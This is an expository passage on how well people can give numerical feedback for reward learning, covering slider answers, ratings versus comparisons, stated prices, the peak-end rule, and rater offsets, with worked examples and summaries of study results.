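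## Can people give the numbers these queries ask for?

In the tests of IDRL, a program answered every question, and its errors averaged out to zero. A person has to turn a preference into a number before answering, and how well they do this depends on whether the question asks for a difference, a rating or a total.

### A slider for differences

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, tested a way to state a difference without typing a number. The person watches two robot trajectories and moves a slider between −1 (the second is much better) and 1 (the first is much better). If d is the difference in reward, the model of an error-free person is

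slider position = d/β when d is between −β and β, and otherwise −1 or 1.

Here β is the smallest difference for which the person pushes the slider all the way, and it varies from person to person. The model then adds a Gaussian error and rounds the result to the nearest mark on the slider. With β = 0.6, a person comparing the apple with the corn aims for 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. For the cherry and the pear, d is 0.8, which is above β, so the person aims for 1.

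When the slider stops short of either end, d equals β times its position. This answers a linear reward query, except that β is unknown. The learner estimates β along with the rewards, and an error in β only rescales the rewards, which is harmless. If the slider is at the end of its range, we learn only that d is at least β.

Wilde and colleagues first simulated 284 users in a driving task with ten features, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the slider answers. They measured how closely the learned feature weights matched the direction of the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. With well-chosen questions, 10 slider answers reached 0.81, while 20 choices between "first", "second" and "about equal" reached 0.79. The slider therefore took about half as many questions for a similar result, but these simulated users followed the learner's model exactly.

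In two studies with real people, participants taught a robot to bring someone a drink. They answered ten questions of each kind and ten more slider questions that tested the learner's predictions, with the sets in random order. The learner chose questions at random in the first study and for information gain in the second. (The first study also included a slider version with chosen questions, which the table leaves out.)

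| | First study (18 people): slider | First study: choice | Second study (14 people): slider | Second study: choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction score (higher is better) | −36.2 | −51.2 | −28.8 | −46.0 |
| People's rating of the robot's final trip, out of 5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Ease of answering, out of 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The slider clearly improved the predictions, and it also did so for random questions when the researchers tested the learner on a mixture of slider answers and choices. But people found the slider harder to use, and the differences in how much they liked the final trip were not statistically significant. The predictions were also poor in absolute terms. The prediction score is the logarithm of the probability the learner gave to all ten test answers. If it is a natural logarithm, a learner that gave all 21 slider positions equal probability would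 score about −30.

The errors were much larger than in the simulations. Wilde and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.35, which best fitted the answers of three pilot participants. With errors that large, somebody who means 0.3 would put the slider anywhere from about −0.4 to 1. If β is 1 and yes-or-no choices follow the linear link, one slider answer is worth about seven choices between the apple and the corn, compared with 91 for one of Lindner and colleagues' simulated numbers. Wilde and colleagues add that such a high standard deviation may mean that their model of the answers is wrong.

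### Ratings against comparisons

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) showed that people's ratings can be less informative than their comparisons, even though a learner can always turn two ratings into a comparison by checking which is higher. This can happen because someone who compares two things doesn't necessarily rate each of them first.

The researchers ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 100 workers. Some workers gave a number for each item, and others saw the same items in pairs and picked the one they thought had the higher value. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. For the taglines and the search results, which have no correct answer, "error" means disagreement between workers.

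| Task | Error, direct comparisons | Error, converted numbers | Median time, comparisons | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
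| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had the lower error in every task. The gap was widest for distances, where the converted numbers were barely better than chance. It was much smaller for the taglines and the search results, the two tasks most like a question about rewards.

The times exaggerate the speed advantage of comparisons, because each comparison covers two items. Ten photographs require ten age estimates but only five comparisons, so each estimate took about 7 seconds and each comparison about 6. For the search results, a rating took slightly less time than a comparison.

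A comparison also gives less information than a number, so Shah and colleagues checked which kind of answer gave better estimates of the actual values. They repeatedly drew five workers from each group, estimated the values from their answers, and put all the estimates on the same scale. The mean squared error for distances was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with numbers. For piano notes it was 0.44 and 0.51, and for spelling mistakes 0.36 and 0.35. In their theory, the error of both methods scales as d/n for n answers about d items, so the better choice depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. They recommend trying both on a few questions with known answers. Rewards have no known answers, but a researcher can ask people the same question twice and see how much their replies vary.

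*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) tested whether direct comparisons and numbers converted into comparisons follow the same distribution in six experiments of this kind. The evidence of a difference was stronger in the more subjective tasks, including those on taglines and search results. But the strength of the evidence depends on the number of answers as well as the size of the difference.

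Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both ratings and comparisons of the same language-model responses. Annotators rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities. They then compared two responses to the same prompt on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The stated differences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. This is encouraging for linear reward queries, which assume that a stated difference equals one rating minus the other. But the annotators had just given the ratings, so they may have tried to stay consistent. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, which suggests that a five-point scale is too coarse for small differences.

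The annotators agreed only moderately on the stated differences, scoring 0.49 on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues raised this to 0.88 by averaging the three most similar answers for each pair and dropping pairs with a wide spread or no clear winner. Discarding answers that disagree raises agreement, so the 0.88 is weak evidence of how well one person can answer.

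They then trained reward models on the data and tested how often each model picked the better response on a standard benchmark.

| Training data | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Which response was better | 91.5 |
| Which was better, weighted by the stated strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The weighting in effect counts a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once. With it, the comparisons did almost as well as the ratings, so most of the ratings' advantage seems to come from their information about preference strength. Using both kinds of data worked best, though by less than a point.

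### Putting a price on a difference

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers of language models need numerical feedback because knowing only which option people prefer isn't enough to resolve trade-offs. The foods illustrate their proof. Suppose two people both prefer the apple to the corn and the cherry to the pear. For the first person, the difference in reward is 0.3 between the apple and the corn and 0.8 between the cherry and the pear. For the second person, these differences are swapped. If a robot can collect either the apple and the pear or the corn and the cherry, the first person wants the corn and the cherry, while the second wants the apple and the pear, even though both give the same answers about single foods.

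The proof assumes that people always pick the option they prefer. If they sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer when the difference between the options is large, enough repeated choices reveal how large the difference is. Whitfill and Slocum reply that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, and that how often people choose an option may not show how much it matters. For example, nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice, though the medical choice matters much more. The second reply is stronger, because a reward model can partly make up for single comparisons by learning from similar pairs, but it can't recover importance from choices that don't reflect it.

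They therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 of these judgements. They trained a reward model so that r(better response) − r(worse response) matches the stated amount as closely as possible. Each judgement therefore answers a linear reward query with weights of 1 and −1. Nobody paid the amounts they stated, and the method assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person. Labellers reported that naming a price took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better response.

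Whitfill and Slocum's most direct test used pairs of language models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on prices, which in effect adds up the three stated differences, picked a model the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. This supports adding up stated differences, at least over three prompts.

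They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the full dataset. It produced the preferred response about equally often whether trained on prices (52%) or on choices (51%). Weighting each case by its price raised these figures to 57% and 53%. On another benchmark, the model trained on prices won 5.9% of comparisons against GPT-4, and the model trained on choices won 3.8%. The model trained on choices did better on matters of style, 67% to 56%. Training on prices therefore seems to affect which cases the model gets right more than how many.

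### Remembering a whole clip

Giving a total is harder than giving a rating or a difference, because people have to remember every part of a clip and add up the rewards. Psychologists have found that people often judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end (the *peak–end rule*), and that its length has little influence (*duration neglect*).

*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes the best-known experiment, which Kahneman and colleagues ran in 1993. Participants held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. A longer trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water warmed to 15°C, which most participants still found painful. When they had to repeat one of the trials, most chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

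Suppose, for example, that each ten seconds is worth −8 at 14°C and −6 during the warmer part. The totals are −48 for the short trial and −66 for the long one. A person who averages the peak and the end answers −8 for the short trial and −7 for the long one. If a learner records these answers as totals, it will assign a reward of +1 to the last 30 seconds, treating mild pain as pleasant.

The learner could correct for the extra weight on the end if the size of that weight were known, but it could not correct for the peak, which is a maximum and so has no fixed weights.

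In 1996 Redelmeier and Kahneman reported similar results for patients who had undergone painful medical procedures. *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* cites clinical pain and unpleasant sounds as cases where lengthening an experience doesn't necessarily change how people judge it if the peak and the end stay the same. It adds that duration may matter when people notice it.

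Rating film clips is closer to rating a robot. *From Experience to Memory* describes an experiment in which participants watched short clips without a plot, moved a slider to show how they felt from moment to moment, and then rated the whole clip. The peak and the end of the moment-to-moment ratings, or a weighted average of the two, best predicted the overall rating.

*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews evidence that the rule weakens when people answer several weeks later and is less reliable for mild, everyday experiences. When people rated a whole day, the average of their feelings, weighted by duration, best predicted their rating, and the end of the day hardly mattered. All these studies asked people about their own feelings. Someone judging whether a robot drove well may pay more attention to the middle of a clip, so the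 results are a reason to check people's totals but don't prove those totals wrong.

Duration neglect suggests asking for averages. Suppose somebody watches a robot collect two apples, then ten, and answers 0.6 both times. If the learner treats the answers as totals, it infers that an apple is worth 0.3 from the first answer and 0.06 from the second. If it treats them as averages, it infers the correct value of 0.6 from both.

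People could also rate a clip as they watch, and a computer could add up the ratings. According to *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*, people in the film experiment gave similar overall ratings whether or not they had also rated the clips from moment to moment, so rating while watching doesn't seem to distort their judgement. However, delayed reactions can make the weights uncertain, as with the button presses mentioned earlier.

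### A constant error in two kinds of question

People can also be consistently generous or harsh. Suppose a rater adds the same constant b, their *offset*, to every answer. If they rate only single states, the learner's estimate of every reward is too high by b, but it still predicts their ratings correctly. If the rater is then asked for the total reward of a clip with N steps, the learner's prediction is too high by Nb, while the rater's answer is too high by only b. With an offset of 0.2 and 40 steps, these errors are 8 and 0.2.

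In general, raising every reward by b raises the expected answer by b times the sum of the query's weights.

| Question | Sum of weights | Excess the learner expects | Excess in the person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of one state | 1 | b | b |
| Average over a clip | 1 | b | b |
| Total of an N-step clip | N | Nb | b |
| Difference between two clips of equal length | 0 | 0 | b |

The learner can therefore safely mix ratings with averages, but not with totals or stated differences. Suppose a rater's only error is an offset of 0.4. They rate the corn at 0.7 instead of 0.3. For a clip in which a robot collects five apples, they give a total of 3.4 instead of 3, which is 0.68 per apple. A learner that uses both answers will conclude that corn is better than apples and choose policy B. Repeating the two questions would only make the learner more confident in this wrong conclusion.

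*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings that could cause this problem even without mixing. Simulated raters score clips of up to 50 steps from 1 to 10, and the learner fits the sum of the steps' rewards to that score. The lowest score, 1, averages 0.02 per step over a 50-step clip, but 0.2 per step if the robot falls and the clip ends after five steps. A learner without an offset could therefore overrate the states just before a fall. This follows from how the scores work, and the paper's experiments don't measure the size of the effect.

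Metz and colleagues compared six types of simulated feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and scores for groups of similar states, in ten simulated environments. The other types often did as well as comparisons or better, and scores for groups of states generally did well. Ratings and comparisons both did worse when the researchers added noise. They also combined the types by training a separate reward model on each and averaging the predictions. The combination matched the best single type for a running robot but did no better than the average type for a two-legged walker. Because the feedback was simulated, these results show that a learner can use numerical ratings, but not how well people can give them.

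Jeon and colleagues combine different types of feedback by assuming that each piece is independent given the rewards. Answers that share a rater's offset violate this assumption, so a learner that ignores the offset will be too confident. Jeon and colleagues point out that if people can choose how to give feedback, their choice is informative. For example, someone who switches a robot off instead of correcting it may think that no small correction would be enough. In the paper's simulations, a learner that took this choice into account could rule out more reward functions. With linear reward queries, the learner usually chooses the type of question, so there is usually no such choice to learn from.

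### Removing the offset

**Fitting it.** The learner can treat b as one more unknown reward, belonging to an imaginary state that every question includes once. The answer is then

y = c · r + b + ε,

which is still a weighted sum, so the exact update still applies. If the rater in the last example also rates the apple, they will answer 1.0. Five times this rating is 5.0, their total for five apples was 3.4, and the difference of 1.6 is four times the offset, so b = 0.4. If each answer also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, this estimate of b has a standard deviation of about 0.13.

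The learner can find the offset b only if the sums of the weights vary. If it asks only for ratings, it can't distinguish a generous rater from a world with higher rewards. If people have one offset for ratings and another for totals, and all the clips are the same length, the learner can't find the general level of the rewards even by asking for both. It then needs a state whose reward is known, such as an empty square that everybody agrees is worth 0. The case for fitting an offset is mathematical, and the experiments by Wilde, Wang, and Whitfill and Slocum don't test it.

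Raters may also stretch or compress the scale. Giving each rater a separate scale multiplies the unknown rewards by another unknown, so the exact update no longer applies. Whitfill and Slocum instead divide each labeller's prices by their standard deviation. This works if everyone sees a similar range of questions. But a labeller who sees only close pairs will have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it will make small differences look large. The combined prices formed a smooth distribution with a single peak, which Whitfill and Slocum take as a sign that the scales match. This is weak evidence, since a mixture of moderately different scales can also have a single peak.

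Shorter clips reduce the gap between the expected total and the rater's answer, which is (N − 1)b for a clip of N steps. Cutting clips from 40 steps to five reduces it from 39b to 4b. Short clips should also make the peak–end rule less of a problem, because the peak, the end and the average have less room to differ. This is an inference from the rule, not a result from experiments with robot clips. But people have to answer more questions about shorter clips to cover the same behaviour.

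**Asking only for differences.** If the learner subtracts one of a person's ratings from another, the offset cancels. If the person states the difference directly and tends to favour whichever option comes second, an offset remains. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The order may have influenced them, or stronger language models may have written more of the second responses. The average stated difference was only 0.06 on a scale from −3 to 3, so any offset was small. Researchers can remove it by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the answers. For example, with an offset of 0.2, a person who values the apple 0.3 more than the corn says it is 0.5 better when it comes second and 0.1 better when it comes first, which averages to 0.3.

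Differences have the best experimental support of the three remedies. People gave useful differences with Wilde and colleagues' slider and with Whitfill and Slocum's prices, although neither experiment compared them with ratings from the same people. Differences are also more efficient if people state them as accurately as they rate single states. When the learner asks about all pairs of d items equally often, the mean squared error of the rewards relative to their average is (d − 1)/(2d) times the error from the same number of ratings, or 3/8 for the four foods. A robot whose trips vary in length still needs a few reliable ratings to determine the general level of the rewards.
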